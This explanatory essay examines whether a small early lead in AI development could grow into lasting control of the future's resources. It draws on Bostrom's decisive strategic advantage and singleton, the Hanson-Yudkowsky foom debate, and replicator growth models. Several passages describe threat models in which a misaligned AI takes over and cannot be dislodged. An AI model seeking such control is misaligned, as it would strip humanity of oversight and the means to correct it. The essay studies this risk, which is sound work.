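# Does a small early advantage decide who controls the future's resources? The single-lineage argument about AI

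## What does the argument claim, and which steps does it need?

The single-lineage argument is one of several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some processes produce more of what drives them. Invested wealth, for example, earns more wealth to invest, and a growing population has more members to breed. Whoever gains a small lead in such a process may pull further ahead. According to the argument, AI development is, or will soon become, such a process, and an early leader could decide what happens to nearly all the matter and energy within reach. The usual analogy is the origin of life, because everything now alive descends from a single ancestral line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, has compared self-improving AI with the first replicator, the first thing on Earth that made copies of itself.

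A lineage is an entity together with its copies and successors. A replicator and its descendants form a lineage, as do an AI system and the systems it builds, or a government and its successors. The founder may matter very little. For example, the first replicator presumably disappeared long ago, but its descendants now live all over the planet.

The process that carries a lineage forward is usually an optimization process, meaning one that searches many possibilities and reliably finds rare ones. Yudkowsky, in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of a car: almost none of the possible arrangements of its parts can travel, but engineers can find one that does. Natural selection also finds rare arrangements, though far more slowly, by keeping whatever replicates best.

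AI research is a special case because AI could take over the research. Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Writers now call this feedback loop, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next, an intelligence explosion.

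### The four steps

Written out, the argument is a chain:

1. A small lead grows. One lineage gets slightly ahead, and the process widens the gap faster than rivals can close it.
2. The larger lead becomes control over rivals. The leader can stop others from catching up or resisting, whether or not it ever uses force.
3. Control extends to resources that nobody yet owns, nearly all of them in space.
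4. Control lasts. Neither outside challengers nor revolt nor a slow change in the winner's own goals undoes it.

Several authors have set out similar chains. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues reconstruct what they call the dominance doctrine from the statements of people who hold it. According to this doctrine, automated AI research makes any lead self-reinforcing, and the leader uses its better AI to build weapons and defences, then shuts down every other AI programme and keeps an unassailable position. Unclaimed resources play no real part in that version. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall reconstructs the argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the fullest statement of the case. Benthall's numbered propositions start with the claim that machine intelligence is easy to improve,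 proceed to an intelligence explosion, and end with a system that determines the fate of the world. He attacks only the claim about easy improvement, which is enough because the conclusion depends on every step.

Bostrom also supplied the standard vocabulary for control over rivals. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A singleton is the world order that might follow. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as one with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A project could be able to take over without doing so, so Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter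 on the subject, asks separately whether a project will attain the advantage and whether it will use it to form a singleton.

Besides an empire, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security while staying almost invisible, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Some of these could arise by agreement, with no early leader. The success of one lineage also doesn't guarantee a singleton, since branches that share an ancestor, such as wolves and deer, can compete with each other.

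Each of the four steps can fail while the others hold. A lead may never grow if diffusion keeps shrinking it. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's knowledge and technology to others by trade, publication, copying, hiring or theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) emphasizes theft in particular. A competitor that could steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, could keep catching up if it was also skilled at using and improving them. The major laboratories are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent such theft soon.

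Even a large lead may not give the leader control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets a demanding test: superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Intelligence alone might not be enough, because someone would have to build the interceptors and drones. *Against racing to AGI* gives the comparatively slow progress of robotics as a reason to doubt that a leader could manufacture them quickly. At a later step in the argument, a treaty could divide the unclaimed resources among many owners. A winner could also break up from within, and Amadori and colleagues say nobody knows whether a state that won an AI race could remain internally stable.

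The argument needs all four steps to hold, so its overall probability can be much lower than that of any single step. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it is about 6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. Judging each step as though the others had not happened could make the answer too low, because a jump in capability big enough to turn a small lead into an enormous one would also make it much easier to control rivals.

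Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a sceptical passage to Grace's guide, agreed in the discussion below it that there were good reasons to expect very fast changes in capability to produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He doubted that the changes would be that fast. Grace wrote that few people believe a single AI project will get to dictate the future, but often because they don't believe one project could become more capable than the rest of the world in under a month. Much of the dispute over world domination is therefore about how leads grow.

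### Two claims about a growing lead

The idea that a small lead grows contains two claims that people often fail to distinguish. The concentration claim is that someone ends up with nearly everything. The early-leader claim is that the winner is whoever was ahead near the start.

Whether one competitor ends up with everything and whether the early leader stays ahead are separate questions. A knockout tournament always ends with one champion, but an impressive win in the first round doesn't guarantee the title. A firm can remain the largest in its industry for a century without ever holding more than a fifth of the market.

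Both patterns are possible with AI, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe mechanisms for each in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same trajectory, which favours whoever started first. But they expect that countries which save and reinvest more of their output, or ignore environmental rules, could expand their industry faster than others, perhaps shifting power decisively. Where a technology is dangerous but good for growth, the actors most willing to cut corners on safety could also get ahead. In those cases, power may become just as concentrated, but in the hands of someone who began behind.

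Christiano's objection is mostly to the early-leader claim. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Even then, he noted in the discussion, the team would produce only a modest fraction of world output, since a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion and the world economy was already several times larger in 2014. His argument is weaker against a large winner. A large country would seem to need a much smaller increase, and Christiano himself thought that in wartime technology might be shared only within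 a handful of competing factions.

As Grace summarises it, Bostrom's case for the early leader is that if progress accelerates steeply enough, a follower only slightly behind could still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, even if the follower is already improving rapidly too. In the historical examples Bostrom considered, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next.

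Which claim matters more depends on the decision. The early-leader claim matters to a government deciding whether to race, because hurrying is much less useful if a latecomer can overtake. Someone who fears any single party ending up in charge has reason to worry about concentration, whoever comes first.

### Who the winner could be

The lineage could be one of three kinds. The first is an AI system that pursues its own goals, together with its copies and the successors it builds. The second is a developer (the company or laboratory that trains the leading systems), together with whoever inherits control of it. The third is a country or a bloc of allied countries.

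What separates these outcomes is mostly who controls the AI. Amadori and colleagues found that people who expect a national victory and people who expect AI to escape control largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligent system could keep it obedient. If they could, the operators win. If they couldn't, the AI does, and humanity faces extinction or permanent disempowerment. (A further group, in their survey, expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order, in which case nobody wins in the relevant sense.)

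The candidates also overlap, and the winner could change partway through. Grace distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, and notes that large powers anticipating an intelligence explosion may want to monitor the developers or take charge of them. A company's lead can then become a country's. A developer may instead sell versions of its system to organisations all over the world, each version adapted to the buyer's purposes. Together, the copies could be far more capable than humanity and still not act as one strategic unit, because they would be working for different owners. Power would remain divided even though one AI lineage was everywhere. For a lineage to win in the sense the argument needs, its members have to pursue roughly the same goals, or at least not give away what they gain.

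Size makes some candidates more plausible than others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, treats a company outgrowing everyone else as less likely than a country doing so, but still "strikingly plausible". MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and allow that nearly all power could end up with one person. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI more likely than a human group to turn a decisive strategic advantage into a singleton, because human groups tend to avoid gambles that risk their own destruction and an AI might not.

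### Why it would be a catastrophe

The single-lineage argument concerns far more than the present world economy. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the energy the Sun gives off, according to UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. Almost everything a future civilisation could use therefore has no owner today, and the argument is about who gets it, if anyone on Earth is in a position to take it.

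Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space, and he considered it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form. He worried about a bad one, because "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state adopts a ruinous system today, other states may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people leave, better technology filters in from abroad, and reformers can point to more successful societies. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because no independent society would exist outside it. Bostrom thought it might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technology also prevented challenges from within. That would be lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as who holds power, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

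A misaligned AI or a small group of humans would be an especially worrying winner. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would have no reason to give up control, and people would have no means of taking it back. A small group of humans could be nearly as hard to correct. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that automated armies and bureaucracies, built to obey, would remove that check. Getting ahead early also doesn't ensure that the leader has good aims, and if cutting corners on safety helps, the competition may select for bad aims.

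However, a disaster doesn't require every step in the chain. An AI could destroy civilisation and be destroyed in the same attack, leaving nobody to use the resources of space. A tyranny that ruled Earth for two centuries and then fell would also be a disaster. If every step did happen, the damage would be larger and there would be no chance to repair it.

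## What is the comparison with the first replicator, and how far does it carry over to AI?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is their word for the sudden jump. Yudkowsky wanted to check whether they agreed about the past before they discussed the future, so on 19 November he posted *The First World Takeover*, a short history of the universe up to the origin of life.

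### A universe without cumulative search

In Yudkowsky's account, not much happened for about nine billion years after the Big Bang. Stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned unusually long didn't pass that trait on to other stars. How common a thing was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it then lasted. The universe lacked cumulative search, in which each new attempt builds on earlier successes.

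Yudkowsky measures how special an arrangement is in bits, where each extra bit halves the chance of getting it by accident. A 40-bit arrangement turns up about once in 2⁴⁰ tries, or roughly a trillion. A 1,000-bit arrangement would take about 10³⁰¹ tries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so he would not expect chance to produce one anywhere.

Then a pattern formed that made copies of itself. It may have been a short strand of RNA, a molecule that can both store information and speed up chemical reactions, or a ring of chemicals, each of which made the next more likely to form. Yudkowsky found the ring worth considering as a reminder that the earlier universe wasn't pure chance either. Long-lived stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools of amino acids more likely, but these chains of causes never closed into a loop.

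He supposes that the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and made 10¹⁰ copies of itself. Someone examining random objects on every planet with tidal pools would then be ten billion times more likely to find the pattern, but the chance would still be only 10⁻²⁰. More importantly, the copies would all be identical. With perfect copying, replicators could have filled the oceans without ever evolving into anything else, such as a bird.

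Yudkowsky therefore thought the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. A few errors produced better replicators, which left more descendants, whose own errors were variations on the improved design. Suppose, for illustration, that a better replicator differs from the original in ten ways, and each change appears in one copy in a thousand. The chance that a single copy has all ten changes is 10⁻³⁰. But if each change is useful by itself, natural selection can collect them one at a time. Each takes about a thousand copies to appear on average, so all ten would take about ten thousand, plus the copies needed for each improvement to spread. If the changes helped only in combination, selection couldn't collect them this way.

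This is also why he says that the search matters rather than the mass. Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator combined. Natural selection uses up matter because it can test a design only by letting it make copies. A device that could calculate how well each pattern would replicate, and then examine patterns similar to the best ones, would find the same designs with much less material.

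In another thought experiment, Yudkowsky deletes several tons of primitive replicators and puts a few dozen modern cells in their place. Life loses nearly all its mass but gains billions of years of search, and he expects the mass to come back in "a handful of easy doublings". (It would take nearer sixty, since a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but many bacteria can double in less than a day.)

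One reader objected that what a process searches for also matters. If a brain had appeared by chance and searched only for good chess strategies, it would have changed nothing. Replication was a search for ways to make more replicators, so every success produced more replicators to continue the search.

When Yudkowsky writes that a small handful of atoms took over the world, he means that the future depended on them, not that they controlled it. Without the first replicator, none of its descendants would exist, whereas a change to some other molecule nearby would have made little difference. The claim is partly a forecast, because he and Hanson both suspected that those descendants would eventually shape the distant stars. As another reader pointed out, living things have so far shaped only the surface of one planet.

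The story also supports the early-leader claim less well than the concentration claim, because the ancestor of all life might not have been the first replicator. Yudkowsky allowed that others might have formed earlier and failed, in which case being first wasn't enough. He thought this unlikely, because if replicators formed easily, life should be common around other stars, and nobody has seen any. Readers replied that intelligence might be the rare step, or that aliens might exist without our having noticed them.

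### From the tidal pool to AI

Yudkowsky compares AI to the first replicator because he thinks both change how search itself works. Natural selection produces better cats, but cats don't improve natural selection. A few products of evolution do improve it, such as sex, which lets a population combine useful genes from different parents. Similarly, scientists have built on each other's discoveries for centuries, but their brains have the same basic parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own design would break this pattern, because it would get better at making improvements. Whether the improvements would then accelerate or gradually stop is a separate question.

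In a comment to Hanson, he wrote that the dawn of life was the only event he would compare with the shift to self-improving optimization. He said this was "just a question of 'How large an event?'" and not a basis for extrapolation, so he was not arguing that AI will take over because the replicator did. Self-improving AI would be new, as replication once was, but it would be a different sort of thing.

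The comparison is most useful for answering the objection that nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. An observer who had watched nine billion years of stars and extended the trend would not have predicted squirrels, so the lack of a precedent is only weak evidence against a sudden change. Yudkowsky thought that predicting such an event requires modeling its causes, and that even then the conclusions will be loose and qualitative. The first replicator can show that a change this large is possible, but a single case can't show how likely another one is.

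A reader, Tyrrell, argued that the analogy fails if people can foresee the change. Nobody could have predicted the first replicator from earlier trends, whereas Hanson already expected machine intelligence to transform the economy and had a view of how. I think this objection matters most for what people can do about the change.

Unlike the molecules that shared a tidal pool with the first replicator, a government or company that expects a self-improving AI can try to build its own, steal one or negotiate limits.

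### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted almost all of the history. He thought life had probably started before Earth formed, which would shorten the nine billion years, but he said this hardly mattered. But he disputed the choice of abstraction, meaning which details to keep and which to ignore.

Whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on how useful it is for answering the question at hand. Hanson's example was a hammer. You need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, and you can ignore its colour. But colour and texture matter if you're deciding whether it would look good on a wall.

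For questions about AI, Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out on other cases over several decades. In those terms, self-improving AI would be a sudden speed-up in growth caused by stronger feedback, and the arrival of humans, farming and industry would be relevant precedents. He thought the next such transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, but he didn't expect a single AI to end up with all the power.

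Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category nearly settles the argument in advance. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because you know how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. Knowing the mechanism can also help you predict the effects of a poison that nobody has drunk. He thought Hanson was relying on a track record when the underlying causes were about to change.

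Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's categories against history. If changes to the search process matter most, growth should have sped up most with natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Farming doesn't fit this pattern, because it brought one of the great accelerations in growth. Writing can hardly have caused that acceleration, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers.

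Yudkowsky answered that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A wolf that uses 10 per cent more energy to hunt 20 per cent better may replace the older kind and still leave fewer wolves, because there are only so many rabbits. He wanted to measure how fast better designs replace worse ones, which is hard to read from fossils. That is reasonable, but it means the historical record can do little to prove him wrong. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data, because otherwise he couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in the theory. Hanson's own evidence was also thin, since he was working from a handful of transitions. He thought there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

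Hanson also put odds on their main disagreement. He gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't correct that figure in his published reply, though he did point out that Good had thought of the intelligence explosion first. Both odds are about a narrow event. They don't cover AI trained on data, as the leading systems now are, or a takeover that came slowly or with plenty of warning.

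### Where the comparison breaks down

When the first replicator appeared, nothing else was doing any cumulative search, so early natural selection could be extremely slow and still win. As Yudkowsky wrote, "In the kingdom of blind chance, the myopic optimization process is king." A self-improving AI would face billions of people, with their accumulated knowledge, and other AIs. It would have to search much better than they do, and we can't estimate from the origin of life how much better it would be.

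The human brain is a closer precedent, and Yudkowsky used it too. Natural selection had been at work for billions of years when human brains appeared, yet people became much faster designers. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. So a newcomer can overtake an established search process. But Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees had no good way to acquire the human innovations, because useful genes rarely cross between species. People can imitate each other, and an AI's rivals may be able to imitate the AI.

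The comparison also imagines a replicator starting in a single tidal pool, whereas several companies are developing advanced AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his rival Elon Musk both said the singularity, a popular name for runaway AI progress, had already begun. Anthropic, a third competitor, expected its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. As of August 2026, though, the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better successors with minimal human guidance, and people still chose the research goals.

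The first replicator also had nobody to trade with, and as Yudkowsky noted, the question of sharing improvements could not arise. AI developers have suppliers, customers and competitors. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including three that narrow the gap: leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on each other's products. He treated the origin of life as an extreme case because it seems to have eliminated every trace of other forms of life on Earth. He thought later transitions were less unequal because information leaked more.

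Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered, but added that competitors share less when their values differ or when they think the first to finish will take everything. An AI project might therefore keep its improvements to itself, though unlike the first replicator, it would have to work to do so.

The first replicator may not have started life alone. *The first major transition* (2026) argues that life began as a union of replicators, the ancestors of today's genomes, with hosts that could reproduce, and that it took off when the replicators evolved to carry instructions for parts of their hosts. This is compatible with common descent, since the union could still have founded a single lineage, but it makes the origin of life look less like the success of one molecule.

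The comparison also fails because the first replicator's design did not survive. Yudkowsky himself says that evolution took over the world, "not the first replicating pattern per se". The replicator had no goals, so nothing was lost when its design disappeared. With AI, people mostly fear that one particular set of goals, a machine's or its owners', will govern everything. If AI followed the replicator closely, the process of AI improving AI would take over, the original systems would vanish, and their successors might have quite different goals. People could still lose everything, but the early leader's goals wouldn't prevail unless it deliberately preserved them in whatever it built.

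### Later versions

Luke Muehlhauser retold the story in *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013). In his version, two disembodied spirits watch the universe, and one finds the idea of squirrels absurd. He continued the story through apes, farming and science to an AI that improves itself. By the end, the comparison has changed to one in which the losers have brains. People are in the position of chimpanzees, unable to negotiate with a cleverer species.

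In 2013, Yudkowsky moved closer to Hanson's economic approach. His technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* analyses the intelligence explosion in terms of "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to obtain more intelligence. A separate section considers whether an explosion would be local or distributed. The replicator story can't separate that question from how an explosion would work, because everything in the story starts in one place.

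*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also draws on evolution. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses human evolution as an analogy for AI training. The analogy helps explain why an AI that seems helpful might not care about people, which is a separate question from whether one AI gets far ahead.

Other writers have asked how well evolution describes AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by philosophers, argues that the most important distinction is between blind and guided selection. Darwin contrasted animal breeders' deliberate choices with nature's unconscious selection, and AI development looks more like breeding. Developers decide which models to keep and copy, so a lineage spreads largely because people want it to, at least while they remain in charge.

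Researchers in artificial life have made something like the tidal pool inside computers. *Computational Life* (2024) reports a major change in dynamics when self-replicating programs arose, and suggests that this happens whatever the replicators are made of. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) likewise treats the appearance of self-replication as the start of evolution in both biological and digital systems. This work supports Yudkowsky's claim that replication changes the rules, but it has little bearing on whether one AI could outpace intelligent rivals.

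The small, obscure starting place may be the part of the comparison that has aged worst. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario that was common a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. As in the tidal pool, the quality of the search matters and the amount of material hardly does. But one commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, judged that computing power had turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky realised, and that it usually gets about half the credit even in the models most favourable to him. If improving AI takes enormous data centres, a would-be winner needs a great deal of material from the start, and its rivals can see the data centres being built.

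## When does a small lead grow, shrink or stay the same?

Whether a small lead grows depends mainly on how a competitor's growth changes with its size. Researchers who study the origin of life describe this with a short equation, which can also serve as a rough model of companies, countries or AI systems:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is a competitor's size, such as the number of copies of a molecule or the output of an economy, and dx/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant k is its efficiency, and the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. If a competitor doubles in size, the amount it adds each day is multiplied by 2^p, which is about 1.4 when p = ½, 2 when p = 1, and 4 when p = 2.

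Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1). The lead ratio, meaning the leader's size divided by the follower's, rises whenever the leader has the higher percentage rate. Suppose both are equally efficient. If p is below 1, the leader has the lower rate, and the ratio falls towards 1. If p is exactly 1, the percentage rate doesn't depend on size, and the ratio stays where it began. If p is above 1, the leader has the higher rate, so the ratio rises, and the difference in rates widens as the leader grows.

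If a leader starts 10 per cent ahead and then grows 100-fold, its lead shrinks to about 0.9 per cent when p = ½ and stays at 10 per cent when p = 1. When p = 2, the leader ends up 11 times as big as the follower.

Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, credit the model to the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith. They give the usual names for the outcomes: "survival of everybody" when p is below 1, "survival of the fittest" when p equals 1, and "survival of the common" when p is above 1. The early-leader claim depends on something like survival of the common, where a competitor can win just by being bigger.

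### Copies that stick together

Chemists have seen growth with p below 1 in the laboratory. In 1986 Günter von Kiedrowski reported it in short strands of modified nucleic acid that copied themselves without enzymes. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (2017). Each copy forms on a template strand and then sticks to it. While the two are stuck together, neither can serve as a template.

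Pairs form when two single strands collide, so they form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of single strands. They separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When the two rates balance, the number of single strands is proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. If nearly all the strands are in pairs, quadrupling the population therefore only doubles the number of single strands available for copying. Chemists call this parabolic growth, and it corresponds to p = ½.

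In parabolic growth, the square root of x rises steadily:

√x(t) = √x(0) + kt/2

Suppose the leader starts at 4 and the follower at 1, with equal efficiency. By the time the follower reaches 121, the leader has reached 144. The gap has widened from 3 to 23, but the ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.2 and will keep falling towards 1.

If the two replicators differ in efficiency, the ratio of their numbers tends to (k₁/k₂)², whatever their starting numbers. A replicator that is twice as efficient ends up four times as common, and the other keeps a fifth of the total. The general exponent is 1/(1−p), so efficiency has a larger effect as p gets closer to 1. With p = 0.9, a replicator that is 10 per cent more efficient ends up 2.6 times as common. With p = 0.99, it ends up nearly 14,000 times as common, which is effectively a monopoly.

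The equation overstates how safe rare competitors are. As x approaches zero, the percentage growth rate k·x^(p−1) goes to infinity, so nothing can die out in the equation. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by modelling single and paired strands separately. A rare strand seldom meets another of its own kind, so it grows exponentially, at a rate with a finite maximum. If that maximum is lower than the rate at which strands wash out of the system, the replicator disappears. "Survival of everybody" therefore has limits, although more kinds can coexist when the total concentration is higher and more strands are paired.

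They then added a replicator whose single strands don't pair up with each other, so it grows exponentially. Only one replicator of this kind can persist at equilibrium. If the total amount of replicator rises, the exponential replicator accounts for the whole increase, and the amounts of the parabolic replicators stay the same. This can happen even if the exponential replicator copies itself more slowly than the parabolic ones. Once the parabolic replicators make up a tiny part of the population, random fluctuations may drive them extinct.

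*Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* (Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi, 2024) reports simulations that started with ten types of short strand in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Nearly all the types survived in large populations with small differences in copying speed. But when the researchers cut the supply of building blocks, competition became harsher and the fittest type could drive out the rest. So p can change with conditions even if the competitors stay the same.

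### Independent copies

If copies separate and don't interfere with each other, each one reproduces at its own rate. This is ordinary exponential growth (p = 1), and the lead ratio at time t is the starting ratio multiplied by e^((k₁−k₂)t). Any difference in growth rates eventually outweighs any starting lead. For example, if a leader starts 100 times as big as a follower and grows at a continuous rate of 5 per cent a year, a follower growing at 10 per cent overtakes it in about 92 years.

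Competitors that grow exponentially are unlikely to have exactly equal growth rates, so the faster-growing one usually wins, even if it starts out behind. A better design that appears a billion years late can still take over from a single copy, unless bad luck destroys it first. Szilágyi and colleagues note that two exponential replicators can coexist only if something keeps their growth rates exactly equal. Dependence on different scarce resources can do this, because each replicator slows down as it uses up its own.

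Peter Schuster, a theoretical chemist, adds in *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today* that exponential selection has the same result whether the total population is growing, constant or shrinking. He calls this a unique feature of exponential growth. Competition for fixed resources is therefore enough for the fittest to win, even if the total population doesn't grow.

### Replicators that help each other

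In 1971 Manfred Eigen proposed the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each one helps to copy the next, and he later developed the idea with Schuster. In a ring of three, A helps to copy B, B helps to copy C, and C helps to copy A. A template must meet its helper to be copied. If all the replicators double in number, there are twice as many templates and each is twice as likely to meet a helper, so the rate of copying quadruples. This gives p = 2, or hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to size.

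In hyperbolic growth the reciprocal of x falls steadily:

1/x(t) = 1/x(0) − kt

If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, with the same k, the leader reaches 110 when kt = 0.9. The reciprocal of the follower's size is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the follower has reached 10. The leader has grown 100-fold and the follower 10-fold, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11.

In this case, the percentage lead grows by the same factor as the leader. A lead of 1 per cent becomes 100 per cent after 100-fold growth, which leaves the leader twice as big as the follower. The effect is much weaker if p is only slightly above 1. After 100-fold growth, a leader that started 10 per cent ahead is about 2.2 times as big as the follower if p = 1.5, but only 1.16 times as big if p = 1.1. How much a lead grows therefore depends on how strong the feedback is and how much growth is left, not just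 on whether growth is superexponential.

Efficiency still matters at the beginning of hyperbolic growth. A competitor facing a 10 per cent lead can win if it is more than 10 per cent more efficient. But once the winner is a thousand times as big, a newcomer must be more than a thousand times as efficient as the winner to grow faster. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016) call this "once-for-ever" selection in *Hypercycle*. It may explain why all life uses nearly the same genetic code and why its molecules have a particular handedness.

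The hypercycle has serious problems as an account of how life began. As of 2016, according to Szostak and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated one in an experiment. Szilágyi and colleagues object that mutations would destroy it, because a mutant can accept help without helping the next member, or can help the wrong member and so cut others out of the ring. They conclude that "it is time to put this model to rest". These objections are about chemistry and don't affect the arithmetic of p = 2. Karev and Koonin give the growth of the world's population as a well-established example of growth with p = 2, though population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

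The first replicator is therefore a weaker precedent for the early-leader claim. Karev and Koonin report that almost all the artificial replicators studied in experiments grow parabolically, which erases early leads. The hypercycle, which would preserve them, is still hypothetical. Under exponential growth, life's common ancestor could have won simply by replicating better than its rivals.

### When growth runs out of room

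Hyperbolic growth can't continue for long. In the example, the formula makes the leader infinitely large when the follower reaches 11. Schuster points out that slower growth, including exponential and parabolic, also eventually exhausts any finite supply. He uses the old illustration of water lilies that double their area every year, so they have only one year of growth left when they cover half the pond.

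The outcome depends on whether the competitors share a pond. If each has its own, with room for 110, the leader fills its pond while the follower is still at 10. The follower then fills its own in about a tenth of the time the leader took. The 11-fold lead is brief, and it matters only if the leader uses it to block the follower in the meantime. If they share one pond with room for 120, it fills when the leader has 110 and the follower has 10. The leader then keeps 92 per cent unless someone takes it away.

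AI developers probably compete for some of the resources they need but not others. One company's discovery about how to train a model doesn't use up the discovery for anyone else. Chips, electricity and land are more like a shared supply, where one company's use leaves less for the others.

### What a head start is worth

People often describe a lead in AI as a head start, measured in months. If two competitors obey the same equation with the same k, the follower reaches every size a fixed time after the leader, whatever the value of p. In the hyperbolic example, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 11 while the delay stayed the same, because growth sped up and the leader grew by a larger factor during each delay.

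If the leader's size has a steady doubling time, the conversion is:

lead ratio = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the head start is six months. If doubling takes 30 years, the leader is 2^(1/60) times as big as the follower, a lead of about 1 per cent. If it takes one year, the lead is 41 per cent, and if it takes one month, the leader is 64 times as big. At the fastest rate Hanson expected, a doubling every week, six months would contain 26 doublings and make the leader about 67 million times as big, if growth could continue that long.

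Suppose both competitors start at the same size and a burst of progress makes each of them eight times as capable before it stops. The lead ratio can never exceed 8, no matter how long the head start is or how short the doubling time. If doubling times change along the way, the lead ratio depends on how many doublings the leader completes during the head start.

The formula also assumes that the follower has to repeat everything the leader did, with none of the leaks that Hanson expected.

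### When the follower can copy the leader

Leaks can be added to the model by working with L, the natural logarithm of the lead ratio. L is zero when the competitors are level, and for small leads it is about the same as the percentage lead. If diffusion closes a fraction δ of L each year, then:

dL/dt = (g₁ − g₂) − δ·L

Here g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates the leader and follower would have without any copying. The lead grows only when the leader's extra growth exceeds the rate at which diffusion shrinks the lead.

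For equally efficient competitors and a small lead, the difference g₁ − g₂ is about (p−1)·g·L, where g is their typical growth rate. With p = 1.5, for instance, a competitor that is 10 per cent bigger has a growth rate about 5 per cent higher, such as 4.2 per cent a year instead of 4. The lead therefore grows only if

(p − 1)·g > δ

At p = 1.5 and growth of 4 per cent a year, the left side is 2 per cent. Diffusion that halves the gap every 35 years would cancel it. If growth rose to 100 per cent a year, diffusion would have to halve the gap about every 17 months. Faster growth therefore favours the leader unless copying speeds up too, which it might, since a follower could use AI to help copy.

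A large lead can grow under conditions that make a small one shrink. Suppose p = 2, the follower grows at 5 per cent a year, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of L each year. A leader twice the follower's size gains 5 percentage points a year from faster growth but loses 6.9 to diffusion, so its lead shrinks. A leader five times the follower's size gains 20 points and loses 16, so its lead widens. The break-even ratio is about 3.5, and it falls as both competitors grow. Small leads would therefore keep disappearing until one happened to pass the break-even ratio and kept growing.

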